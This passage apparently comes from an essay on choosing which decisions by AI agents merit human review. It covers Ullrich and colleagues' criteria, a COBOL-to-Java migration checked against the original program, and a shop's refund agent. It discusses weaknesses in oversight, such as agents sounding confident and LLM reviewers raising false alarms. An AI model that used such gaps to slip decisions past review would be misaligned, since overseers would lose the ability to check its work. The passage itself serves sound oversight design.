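Other cases will be less clear, and Ullrich and colleagues leave open how to assess the criteria and weigh them against one another. It is even uncertain whether the effort needed to check a choice should count for or against reviewing it. A choice that takes a lot of effort to check is a poor use of a reviewer's time, but it may also be one that nobody else will catch. They suggest that a choice with high impact and weak evidence may deserve review even if checking it takes a lot of effort. They also warn against relying on how confident the agent sounds or how minor a choice looks, because a local detail can affect a whole system.

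An agent's work is easier to check when there is something to compare it with. Ullrich and colleagues describe a project in which agents moved more than a million lines of code from COBOL, an old programming language, to Java, and the team could check whether the new program behaved like the old one. The shop has nothing similar to compare its refunds with. It could have a language model fill in the table for each new choice, but some models produce so many false alarms when used as reviewers that their ratings might not narrow the list much. The shop should also review a few randomly selected runs, in case an important choice ranked low.
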